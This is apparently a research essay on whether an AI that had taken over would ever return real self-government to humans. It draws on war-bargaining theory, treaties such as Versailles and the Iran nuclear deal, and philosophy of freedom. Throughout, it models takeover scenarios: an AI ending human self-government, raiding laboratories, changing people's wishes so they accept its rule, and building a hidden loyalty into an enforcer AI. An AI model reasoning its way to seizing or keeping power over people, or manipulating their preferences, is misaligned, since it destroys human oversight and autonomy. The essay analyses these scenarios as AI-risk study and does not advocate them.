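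It also matters why such an AI would have taken power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should grant AIs harmless things they want, such as a high score from a grader, as long as the AIs do not behave dangerously. A satisfied AI would have little to gain from rebelling. The post warns that this would not keep people safe forever, since there would still be a high risk of an AI vastly more powerful than humanity taking control. One reason, given in *Risk-Averse AIs*, is that an AI that cares mainly about certainty will rebel if it thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep paying it.

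An easily satisfied AI might therefore have seized power because it did not trust people to keep giving it what it wanted. If it returned power, it would again depend on them to provide for it, or at least not to attack its reserve. It might refuse for the sake of its safety, even though it would not mind giving up the galaxies.

### Settling with a rival or welcoming one

A rival might settle for less than it could take, which would lower *L*. In the main example, if the rival settled for a tenth of the AI's holdings, the expected loss would still be 10,000 times the value of freedom. The AI would leave people unwatched only if it expected to lose less than a hundred-thousandth of its holdings in a settlement.

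Settling with rivals could also make them more likely. People would have more reason to build a superintelligence if they knew it would receive a share of the galaxy, so *p* could rise as *L* fell. The dominant AI might do better to offer people a share in advance, as long as they could not use it to build a rival and demand more.

The AI might even welcome a rival if it cared about what humans wanted and expected the rival to serve them. Suppose it thought that resources in the rival's hands were worth a fraction *k* of what they were worth in its own. It would then leave people unwatched when

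*v* > *p*(1 − *k*)*L*

In the main example, *k* would have to be above 0.99998, meaning the AI would have to think the rival's use of resources was almost exactly as good as its own. Such an AI would nearly share human goals, which a lenient AI, by definition, does not. If the AI thought the rival's use was half as good, its expected loss would fall only by half. If people failed to build what they intended, *k* might be close to zero.

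### Whether slight kindness would aim at what people want

An AI could care about people and still not value anything they would recognise as freedom. Christiano and Soares argued about this in a separate exchange. Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks they would use more than a millionth of their resources this way. He would be surprised if anyone could be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans. AIs learn from human writing, and developers train them to behave kindly.

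Soares doubted that humans are kind in this sense. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend the money helping the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise want to improve people according to its own ideas. It could also grant their wishes too literally, so that only the most careful people escaped harm.

Christiano answered that most people would notice if the creatures they were helping hated the help, and would try something else. Trying to respect someone's preferences often involves respecting their autonomy. Soares worried more about a series of changes that people would accept one at a time, but that would lead to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange persuaded Soares to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them.

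Another participant questioned whether kindness would survive long reflection. People once cared about pleasing the gods, and many stopped when they no longer believed such gods existed. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea and care about something else instead. Christiano doubted that humans would abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they had more time to think. Neither could test this, since nobody has watched a mind reflect for that long.

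In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an AI some human values differs from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them at a low weight might turn to them once it had satisfied its other goals. An AI with only some of them could produce a future that people would hate. It might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone, and the first person to master the simulated world could rule the others until the stars died out. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

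Christiano has the better case on survival, since an AI that cared even slightly about what people wanted could find out that they did not want to die. Soares's doubts are more serious for freedom, because people disagree about what it requires, and the AI would have a selfish reason to prefer whichever interpretation made a rival AI least likely.

An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" could also change what they wanted. If it gradually made people content with its rule, they would stop trying to build a rival, and it could leave them unwatched at very little risk. They might then have everything they asked for. Greenblatt counts some changes of this kind as deaths, such as if an AI rewired people's brains without their informed consent so that they strongly approved of it.

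## Why a human promise not to build a rival might not be believed

An AI that did not want to change people's wishes could offer them a treaty instead. Humans would get real power back in return for a promise that they and their descendants would never build a superintelligence. Both sides might prefer this to the AI keeping all the power. Premise 5 is that the treaty would fail because the AI could not rely on humans to keep the promise.

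### The commitment problem

Political scientists have studied failures of this kind as a cause of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational leaders sometimes cannot reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and nobody can force it to comply.

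Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly helps people trust each other in many other dealings, but it doesn't help here because a dead man cannot retaliate.

The same problem arises when one side expects the other to overtake it. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute an annual income. The winner of a war would take all of it, but the fighting would permanently destroy 20 percent. A has a 70 percent chance of winning today but will have only 40 percent once B has grown. If A attacks now, it can expect 56 percent of the income (0.7 × 0.8). If it waits, B can demand the 48 percent it could then expect from a war (0.6 × 0.8), which leaves A with 52 percent.

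A permanent split of 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B would be better for both than an immediate war, from which B could expect only 24 percent. But A attacks because it can foresee that B would have no reason to accept 40 percent once it could insist on 48.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this model. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers war when

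Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Here Δ is the coming rise in the other side's chance of winning, and *d* is the share of the income that war would destroy. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.24 and A attacks. If B's chance of winning were to rise only from 30 to 50 percent, the left side would be 0.16 and A would do better to wait. The danger of war therefore comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

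Fearon points out that in this model the two sides can fail to agree even if neither is dishonest or aggressive and both understand each other's motives perfectly. In 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria-Hungary would not attack before Russia grew stronger. But once Russia had grown stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a bolder policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon adds that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

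A dominant AI could have the same fear of entirely sincere humans. They might never plan to attack it, but if they had their own superintelligence, they could ask for half the galaxy and the AI might have to agree.

The difficulty is greater when one side would be handing over a source of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. An AI that returned territory, industry and laboratories to humans would be making a far larger concession of the same kind.

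### When prevention is worthwhile

In these examples the rising side grows stronger whatever anyone decides. A human project to build a rival would be a choice, and people might be able to hide it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study this situation. If a state can see perfectly whether its opponent is arming, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the opponent from trying. If the opponent can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The first state knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the opponent is arming.

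The state weighs the expected shift in power against the cost of preventing it. In a simplified form, it acts when

*π*Δ > *c*

where *π* is the probability that the other side is secretly arming, Δ is now the share of its holdings that the state expects to lose if it lets this happen, and *c* is the share it would lose by acting. If a hidden weapons programme would eventually take 20 percent of what a state has, and a preventive war would take 10 percent, the state should attack only if it thinks the programme more likely than not to exist.

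The threshold is far lower for a dominant AI. Suppose a secret human project would have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a rival that would take half of what the AI has, so Δ is 0.0005. Suppose also that the AI could stop all such projects by ending human self-government, that it values that self-government at a billionth of its holdings, and that ending it would use up another trillionth. The AI would then gain by ending self-government if it thought the chance that such a project existed was above about one in 500,000.

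An AI that valued human self-government at a thousandth of its holdings would not end it on these numbers, even if it were certain that people were building a rival. It would look for a narrower response, such as raiding the laboratory it suspected. If a raid used up a trillionth of its holdings and did no other harm, the AI would order one even if it saw only a one in 500 million chance that the laboratory was building a rival. People might then keep their governments but face a great many raids, nearly all of them on innocent researchers.

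An AI might be more patient if it were unsure how quickly humans could grow stronger. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that the usual models predict too many wars because they assume states know about future shifts in power. When states have to estimate these shifts from past and present strength, and keep revising their estimates, commitment problems still cause wars, but less often. This is a good reason for an AI to watch how people develop before restricting them, though a weaker one if the decisive change would come suddenly, since the AI might not have time to revise its estimate.

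### Human plans to sabotage a rival's AI

People already reason this way about one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power will let a competitor build an AI that could give it lasting dominance. The competitor could use the AI to dictate to everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

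Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly drastic measures. States would begin by spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the training data or making chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, followed by physical attacks on data centres. In dire circumstances, states might threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the milder measures would usually be enough. They have little faith in promises, and dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

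The proposal is a prediction and a recommendation, so it is not evidence that states would behave this way. The history it draws on is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. People evidently find the argument for prevention natural but often decide that acting on it is too dangerous, whereas a dominant AI would have much less to fear from acting.

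In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, each state can sabotage the others, so each has a reason to be moderate. But a dominant AI could sabotage any human project, and people could do little in return.

### How far theories of war apply after a takeover

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same body of theory to AI. He considers AI systems that could replace human workers across much of the economy, have goals that conflict with ours, and are about as powerful as humanity. He thinks war between such systems and humanity would be fairly likely even if both sides were rational.

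Part of the problem is that humans and AI systems would disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores cannot be converted into odds of victory, no such war has ever happened, and weapons that harm one side may not harm the other. The two sides would also lack what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, the obvious stopping places that help enemies limit a war. Human armies can spare each other's cities and expect the same in return, but AI systems might have no cities or civilians.

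Commitment problems would arise because AI would keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, so people could not expect it to keep a bargain it had made when it was weaker. Goldstein notes that some bargains would themselves shift power. Allowing an AI to improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, and accepting an off-switch would make it weaker, so there is no neutral compromise on either question.

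Goldstein limits the analysis to AI of roughly human-level power because, as the gap between two sides widens, the stronger one loses less and less by fighting. Models of strategy don't apply to people stepping on anthills, for example. The analysis therefore fits the transition period much better than the time after a takeover. A dominant AI would win a war with almost no losses, so it would not be bargaining to avoid one and would offer people power only out of leniency. The two sides would also disagree less about who would win.

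The point about bargains that shift power also applies here, with the roles reversed. Before a takeover, people have to decide whether to let an AI improve itself, and afterwards the AI has to decide whether to let people build AI. While the AI keeps its power, there may be no shift for it to worry about, but a generous treaty would create one. The AI, as the stronger side, can therefore avoid the commitment problem by offering people nothing.

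Schelling observed that a shoreline makes an obvious stopping place because everyone can tell when an army has crossed it. A ban on superintelligence lacks such a clear line because AI becomes more capable by degrees, so a treaty would probably need to limit compute instead.

People would have their own reasons to doubt the treaty. A threat works only if the other side believes it will be safe once it complies, and a much stronger power can easily break that assurance. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, gives the example of Libya, whose leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up a nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2011, NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. North Korea's leader had reason to be sceptical when an American official suggested in 2018 that his country might follow the Libyan model.

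Humans who expected the AI to take back the power it had returned would have a strong motive to build a rival as insurance. The AI would know this, so its own unreliability would make their promise less believable.

Debs does not think doubtful assurances are enough to cause a war. In the paper's model, a weak side that expects worse terms later asks for more at the beginning. War comes from the strong side's temptation to crush its opponent so that it never has to make another concession. Neither point helps humans much. Asking for more would mean asking for extra territory, hardware or independence, which the AI would be most afraid to give. And an AI that wanted to end the problem permanently could keep people powerless.

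### Why humanity is a poor promiser

Theories of war usually treat each country as a single decision-maker, but humanity is about eight billion people with no common government. It is therefore unclear who could make a promise not to build a rival AI. Even if a world assembly signed a treaty and nearly everyone approved of it, the treaty might not bind the few people most likely to break it.

The more groups that could break the promise, the less likely it is to hold. Suppose a million groups have the means to start a project, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any generation. The chance that they all keep the promise is about 37 percent over one generation and about one in 22,000 over ten. Most attempts would presumably fail, and if only a large country could build a rival, there would be far fewer such groups. But an AI that wanted to rely on the promise alone would need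 each group to be extraordinarily trustworthy.

A group might also gain from breaking the promise even if humanity as a whole would lose. Powell describes how this can happen within a country. Suppose whichever party is in office controls 80 percent of the country's resources and the opposition gets the rest. The ruling party has a 30 percent chance of staying in office if there is peace, and an 80 percent chance if it fights a war and wins. The country would have a 90 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of its resources. The ruling party can then expect 38 percent of the country's present resources from peace and 49 percent from war, so it prefers war, although the country can expect to lose 28 percent. The opposition would do better to promise the ruling party future resources in exchange for peace, but it cannot bind itself to hand them over once it is in office.

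Human factions living under a dominant AI could face a similar temptation. A party, company or religious movement that built a superintelligence might hope to rule other people as well as free them. Most would probably not try, because with the other figures unchanged, the party would need about a 70 percent chance of victory to justify the attempt, and few groups could expect odds that high against an AI that had already defeated humanity. The groups most likely to try would be those with almost nothing to lose and those that badly misjudged their chances.

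Later generations would be even harder to bind. They would inherit the restrictions without having agreed to them, and they might not know why their ancestors did. Powell mentions that one Congress cannot bind the next, and a treaty with a superintelligence might have to last for millions of years. Much longer human lifespans would ease this problem because the people who made the promise would still be alive, but they could change their minds.

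Nuclear weapons have spread less than this reasoning might suggest. Many countries that could build them have chosen not to for decades, even as their governments changed. However, building a nuclear weapon has so far taken a state's resources, and even one successful rival could be too many for the AI.

### States barred from a weapon

Countries have several times had to live under limits that a stronger power imposed or demanded. The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, restricted its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied officers inspected factories and barracks until early 1927. Germany kept its own parliament, courts and industry, although foreign troops occupied part of the Rhineland until 1930.

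Germany began to cheat on the Treaty of Versailles almost at once. Its army trained pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union, and a German-owned company in the Netherlands designed submarines. Democratic governments did much of this in the 1920s, before Hitler took power. In 1935, Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription. The next year, German troops marched into the Rhineland, where the treaty did not allow them, and Britain and France only protested. By then the Allies had mostly lost the will to enforce the treaty, so their ability to detect violations made little difference.

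After the Second World War, the victors occupied Germany and Japan and then gave back most of their sovereignty. West Germany regained it in 1955, when it joined NATO. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and an agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact, checked its factories and stocks. West Germany then built an army of nearly half a million. The wartime Allies kept certain rights over Berlin and German reunification until 1991. Under the treaty that ended those rights, Germany renewed its promise about weapons and accepted a limit of 370,000 troops.

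The American occupation of Japan ended in 1952. The peace treaty put no limit on Japan's forces, but the constitution it had adopted during the occupation renounced war and the means of waging it. A security treaty also let the United States keep troops there. Japanese governments have since interpreted the constitution loosely enough to maintain a large, modern military. They have not built nuclear weapons, although the country owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs. Most of this is in Britain and France, and international inspectors monitor the rest in Japan.

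The two countries have kept these promises for over seventy years, including under generations who never made them. They had good reasons to, since the United States promised to defend them, trade with their former enemies made them rich, and many of their citizens came to dislike nuclear weapons. The United States also valued them as allies against the Soviet Union, which gave both countries some influence over how it treated them.

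Iran's experience was much worse. A 2015 agreement with six world powers allowed it to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. These limits were to last 15 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the main sites continuously. Iran kept its government, its armed forces and a civilian nuclear industry, and the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

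Although inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Some were hit again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

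The attacks did great damage, but they left the inspectors with much less information. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the IAEA knew nothing about the state of Iran's enriched uranium. In November, the agency was worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the inspectors did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

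None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair the damaged sites, according to Sky News Arabia's *غروسي* ("Grossi"). Iran refuses unlimited inspections while it is under military threat. Its ambassador to the agency argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. Even if one rejects that argument, a country that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its most valuable sites from anyone who might reveal where they are.

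### When the enforcer is a superintelligence

A superintelligence would not have the weaknesses that let Germany rearm. Its police would not tire of inspecting factories, and no election or fear of casualties would make it hesitate. People might also have no foreign country in which to hide a training school, at least until some of them settled far from the AI's machines.

Powell shows that a state may attack a threat it could deter if deterring it forever would take more resources than removing it. In 1953, President Eisenhower feared that having to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A dominant AI could probably police humanity with a tiny share of its resources, so it would also have little reason to get rid of people to save resources.

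The United States could abandon the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran because it was so much stronger, which suggests that a dominant AI could abandon a treaty with humans even more easily. The AI would also depend less on human cooperation to find out what humans were doing. Human inspectors might lose access after an attack, but an AI with its own sensors everywhere could punish one group and keep watching the rest.

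West Germany and Japan are the most encouraging precedents, but the conditions that made their promises last would be hard to reproduce. A dominant AI would not need people as allies or customers. It could still give them medicine, wealth and protection, and they might come to accept the ban as most Germans and Japanese accepted theirs, which would mean fewer attempts to build a rival. But the AI would have to decide how far to rely on that acceptance, and if people built a rival anyway, the consequences for the AI would be far more serious than those of a Japanese bomb would have been for the United States.

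### Remedies and the independence they leave

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. Among Europe's great powers, a state that gained territory might let its rivals make compensating gains so that they would not fear it. Humans could similarly hand over their most advanced chip factories before they received anything. They would keep their own governments but depend on the AI for hardware.

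Inspection deals with the problem more directly. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, people who knew that the AI would detect any project in time would not start one, so the AI could be at peace with them without trusting them. If inspections did no more than reveal violations, people would be about as independent as West Germany was after 1955, but they would lack the influence it had over its inspectors as an ally. The inspections might also never end.

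The AI could also return power in stages and stop if anything went wrong. Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's that offers some support for this. In it, two states bargain repeatedly over land, and whoever has more land is more likely to win a war. If each small transfer changes the odds only slightly, the states never fight, and one keeps conceding a little more land each time the other asks.

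In the simplest version, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the demands grow by *c*(1 − δ)² each round. Here *c* is what a war would cost the side giving way, measured in rounds of income from all the land, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next round compared with this one. If *c* is 1 and δ is 0.99, the growing state gains a ten-thousandth of the land each round and eventually gets everything. If *c* is a billionth, as it might be for a dominant AI, the demands grow by a ten-trillionth of the land each round. An AI that could still defeat people easily would therefore hardly ever have to give them more than it wanted to.

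The result fails if a transfer makes one side much stronger all at once. In Powell's version of the model, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, it takes a jump of about 25 percentage points in the odds of winning to make fighting certain. If war would destroy only a billionth, a jump of about a billionth would be enough. Land and factories can change hands gradually, but completing a superintelligence could be a very large jump. People could also behave well through every early stage because they expected to be much freer at the last one, so the AI would learn little about whether they would keep their promise then. People would govern themselves only with the AI's permission as long as it could reverse each stage, and it would have to trust them once it could not.

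Penalties would leave people alone until somebody broke the rules. The AI might threaten to end a settlement's self-government if anyone there tried to build a rival, which would give the residents a reason to watch one another. But a group that expected to succeed would not fear the penalty, since the superintelligence it built could protect it. The penalty would also fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong, so a lenient AI might be unwilling to carry it out. People who guessed this would not take the threat seriously.

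A more ambitious remedy would be for humans and the dominant AI to jointly design a new AI to enforce the treaty against both of them, like the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack. If they gave it enough power, it could stop people from building a rival and stop the dominant AI from taking back the power it had returned to them. Goldstein makes a related proposal for the period before a takeover, suggesting that people might reduce the risk of war by letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. After a takeover, the dominant AI would decide whether humans could take part.

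A joint AI would be the only one of these remedies to protect people and the dominant AI from each other. It would also be the hardest to trust. The dominant AI would be much better than people at design, so they could not easily tell whether it had built in a hidden loyalty to itself. If it had built the joint AI without one, it would be giving up its supremacy, which it might consider as dangerous as a human rival. If the design worked, people would have a lasting share in decisions about the galaxy, but they would still live under a superintelligence they could not overrule.

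## Whether self-government under a ban on rival AI is real autonomy

People who lived under a superintelligence they could not overrule might still have their own parliaments, courts and elections. Whether they would be autonomous depends on what autonomy means. If it means that people can do most of what they want, a dominant AI could grant it while banning only the building of a rival, and the argument that the AI could never return real power would fail. If it means that nobody can overrule them, the AI could not grant it without giving up its supremacy. The argument would then succeed, but almost trivially, because no ruler who intends to stay in power can let its subjects remove it.

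### Non-interference and non-domination

Philosophers have developed both meanings as theories of freedom. If freedom is non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. If it is non-domination, as Philip Pettit argues, they are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing reliably controls it. Some philosophers think publicly known rules can provide that control, while others think it must come from the people affected.

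The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the difference with a colony that its empire barely governs. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom means non-interference, the colonists are now less free, which many people find hard to believe.

A narrow ban on AI research would interfere with few people directly. If 50,000 researchers had to change careers, in line with Scher and colleagues' estimate, that would be about one person in 160,000 worldwide. Everyone else would lose the chance to own a more capable AI than the ban allowed. That loss could matter a great deal, although a lenient AI could provide many of the same benefits itself.

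If freedom is non-domination, narrowing the ban would not solve the main problem, because the AI could still overrule people. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference. If they are right, people could be quite free under a superintelligence with stable goals, because they could count on it to leave them alone. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master still dominates people, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character.

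The critics' view is more attractive when people can verify that the master is reliable, and people under a dominant AI mostly could not. But non-domination cannot be all that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always by known rules that nobody can apply arbitrarily, so that they have hardly any choices even though they have no master. An AI that mostly left people alone would therefore give them something valuable, even if Pettit is right that they would not be free.

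### Sparrow and Luck on a friendly master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control, they might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even the lucky outcome would be disastrous. A kind owner may let a pet run all over the house, but can put a stop to it at any time.

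Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would be a benevolent dictator, even if it first asked them what they wanted. A republic's government has to justify its actions to citizens, who can check it if they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could listen to every human objection and still be impossible to overthrow. People who knew they lived at its mercy would have good reason to flatter it, and would find it hard to make plans without worrying about its reaction.

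A ban on rival AI would help make the ruling AI impossible to overthrow. *Digital Domination* (2025) discusses Pettit's idea of "antipower", which lets people exercise power in return over those who govern them. After a takeover, a rival superintelligence might be the only antipower humans could hope for, so the ban could leave them with none.

A rival AI would make people free only if they could control it. By Sparrow's reasoning, a human-built superintelligence that nobody could overthrow would be a new master, even if it were friendly. Two superintelligences of similar strength might restrain each other and leave people some room, but they might also go to war or agree to rule together. Lifting the ban would give people only a chance of freedom, perhaps a small one.

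In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same reasoning would count against God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in human lives at any time, and nobody could remove such a being from power. Anyone who opposes a friendly superintelligence because it would dominate people should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, including some who do not believe in God but wish they could.

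Luck avoids it by denying that people should want to be completely free. In one of Luck's examples, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself. People become decadent and fearful, and set out to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let them, whereas one that could dominate people would stop the attack. Luck thinks the second AI would be better, and that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still interfere when that is right.

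Parents are a more familiar example. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that ending all parental domination would deprive children of care and intimacy they need. Parents should therefore dominate their children as little as good care allows.

Luck's reply depends on the dominator being the right kind of agent, and Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, find the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic even if people understand how the AI works, and more so if they do not. People who could not follow the AI's reasoning would struggle to tell a justified intervention from a selfish one.

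A lenient dominant AI fits Luck's description worse than a friendly one does. It seized power without consent, and it would ban rivals mainly to protect that power. The ban might still be good for people, since a rival could escape their control or start a war that killed them. But parents usually give up their power as children grow up, whereas this AI would have more to fear from people as they became more capable.

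### The comparison with physics

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov compares life under a superintelligence to life under the laws of physics, which people obey without being coerced. On this view, a superintelligence could shape the whole world and still leave people's decisions to them.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares a superintelligence to the physical world, which carries out everything a person does while the person still decides what to do. Similarly, a computer has to follow a program's instructions, because changing a step would mean running a different program. A superintelligence could therefore predict people's decisions, and even carry them out, without making them itself. If it rewrote someone's brain, the decisions that followed would no longer be that person's own.

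The post also suggests how to recognise subtler interference. One would imagine many lives a person might lead without a superintelligence or a skilled swindler altering their mind. Together, the person's decisions in those lives would show what they would legitimately choose. A reader objected that people might also lose their free will by relying on the AI so much that they never developed skills such as self-control.

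Comparing the ban to a physical law is a good answer to the worry that people's decisions could not be their own in a world run by a superintelligence. It does not show that they would be free from domination, because a physical law has no will. Gravity affects the AI as well as people, and it does not get stronger when somebody designs a better rocket. The AI would have chosen the ban for its own benefit and exempted itself, and it could change its mind at any time.

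The ban would be more like a law of physics if the AI could not change it. The AI could build machines that destroyed any rival project and ignored everything else, then give up the ability to alter them. People could then plan their lives around the ban without wondering what the AI would forbid next. Sparrow makes a similar concession about an AI designed so that it could never want to act against human interests. He doubts that humans could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that its fixed idea of those interests might be wrong. An AI could impose the limit on itself, but people would need some way to confirm that it had.

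If the AI denied people direct access to the physical world, as Nesov suggests it might, they could live in a simulation whose laws made a rival impossible to build. The ban would look to them exactly like a law of physics. But the AI would still dominate them as long as it could rewrite the simulation's laws.

### Three tests

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Hardly anyone would say this ended its self-government. Its own leaders made the decision, and the treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Pettit gives an example with the same structure, in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads. Bob can stop her drinking tonight, but he does not dominate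 her, because he is following her instructions.

A ban on rival AI could be like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if people chose it and could withdraw from it, as North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003. A state that expected its enemies to bomb it for leaving would have the same legal right to leave but could not safely use it. People under a dominant AI would be in a still weaker position, because giving notice would only prompt the AI to stop them. They could not repeal the ban even if they had voted for it unanimously.

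Residents of Washington, D.C. have elected a mayor and council since the 1970s, but Congress can overturn any law the council passes, and the city has no voting member in Congress. In 2023 Congress blocked a rewrite of the city's criminal code. This was its first formal disapproval of a local law in more than thirty years, though it had often restricted the city through its budget. If freedom is non-interference, Congress reduced the city's freedom only when it blocked laws or spending. Pettit would say the city was also less free in the years when Congress blocked nothing, because the council still had to consider what Congress would tolerate.

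Legal powers are a poor guide to domination. Canada's constitution still lets the British government disallow a Canadian federal law within two years, but Britain has done so only once, in 1873, and could not realistically do so today. A dominant AI, by contrast, could give up every legal right to overrule a human parliament and still be able to overrule it whenever it liked.

People could be free in everything except AI research. They could choose their governments, trade, travel, worship as they please and settle other planets. They might face less day-to-day interference than almost anyone alive now. A visitor could easily think they had chosen to give up superintelligence, as South Africa chose to give up its nuclear weapons.

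The visitor would learn more by asking what would happen if the people voted to change the ban. If the vote took effect, they would be self-governing, with one unusual law. If the AI could ignore the vote, it would dominate them in everything else too, because whatever let it forbid this research would let it forbid anything. The English writer Joseph Priestley made the same point about the American colonies in 1769, arguing that a power able to make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

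### Whether the ban would stay narrow

Even people who cared only about non-interference would need to know what counted as AI research. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that convinced many researchers in 2012 that neural networks worked, drew on several fields. Its developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Its design owed much to research on how cats see, and its training method applies the chain rule, which is taught in first calculus courses. A censor in 1980 trying to prevent modern AI would have had to recognise the danger in all of these or ban many harmless things.

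A dominant AI would be a much better judge of which research was dangerous. It could allow research that only looked threatening, but it might also notice indirect routes to a rival that no human had thought of. If controlling hardware were not enough to prevent a rival, it might have to suppress ideas, which could come from almost any branch of mathematics.

An AI that cared only slightly about human freedom could ban one field of research after another. Suppose it values that freedom at a billionth of its holdings, and a thousandth of that value comes from the freedom to do research in a particular field. If a rival would take half of what the AI has and no gentler safeguard works, the AI should ban the field whenever open research there adds more than a one in 500 billion chance of a rival. Many fields could exceed that limit. People would lose little with each ban, but a few hundred bans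 would take away much of their science.

People would also find it hard to challenge the AI's decisions. If it banned a branch of statistics, it could justify the ban only by explaining how that branch might lead to a superintelligence, and it would want to withhold that knowledge. Governments have a milder version of this problem. American officials can order an inventor to keep an invention secret to protect national security, but the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. Other officials can also check the reasons for the order, whereas there might be no human able to check the AI's reasons for a ban.

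In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. People cannot follow opaque reasoning because they lack the tools to read it, and better tools might help. They could not follow incomprehensible reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects a superintelligence's decisions to be incomprehensible if its advantage comes from kinds of thinking that humans cannot do.

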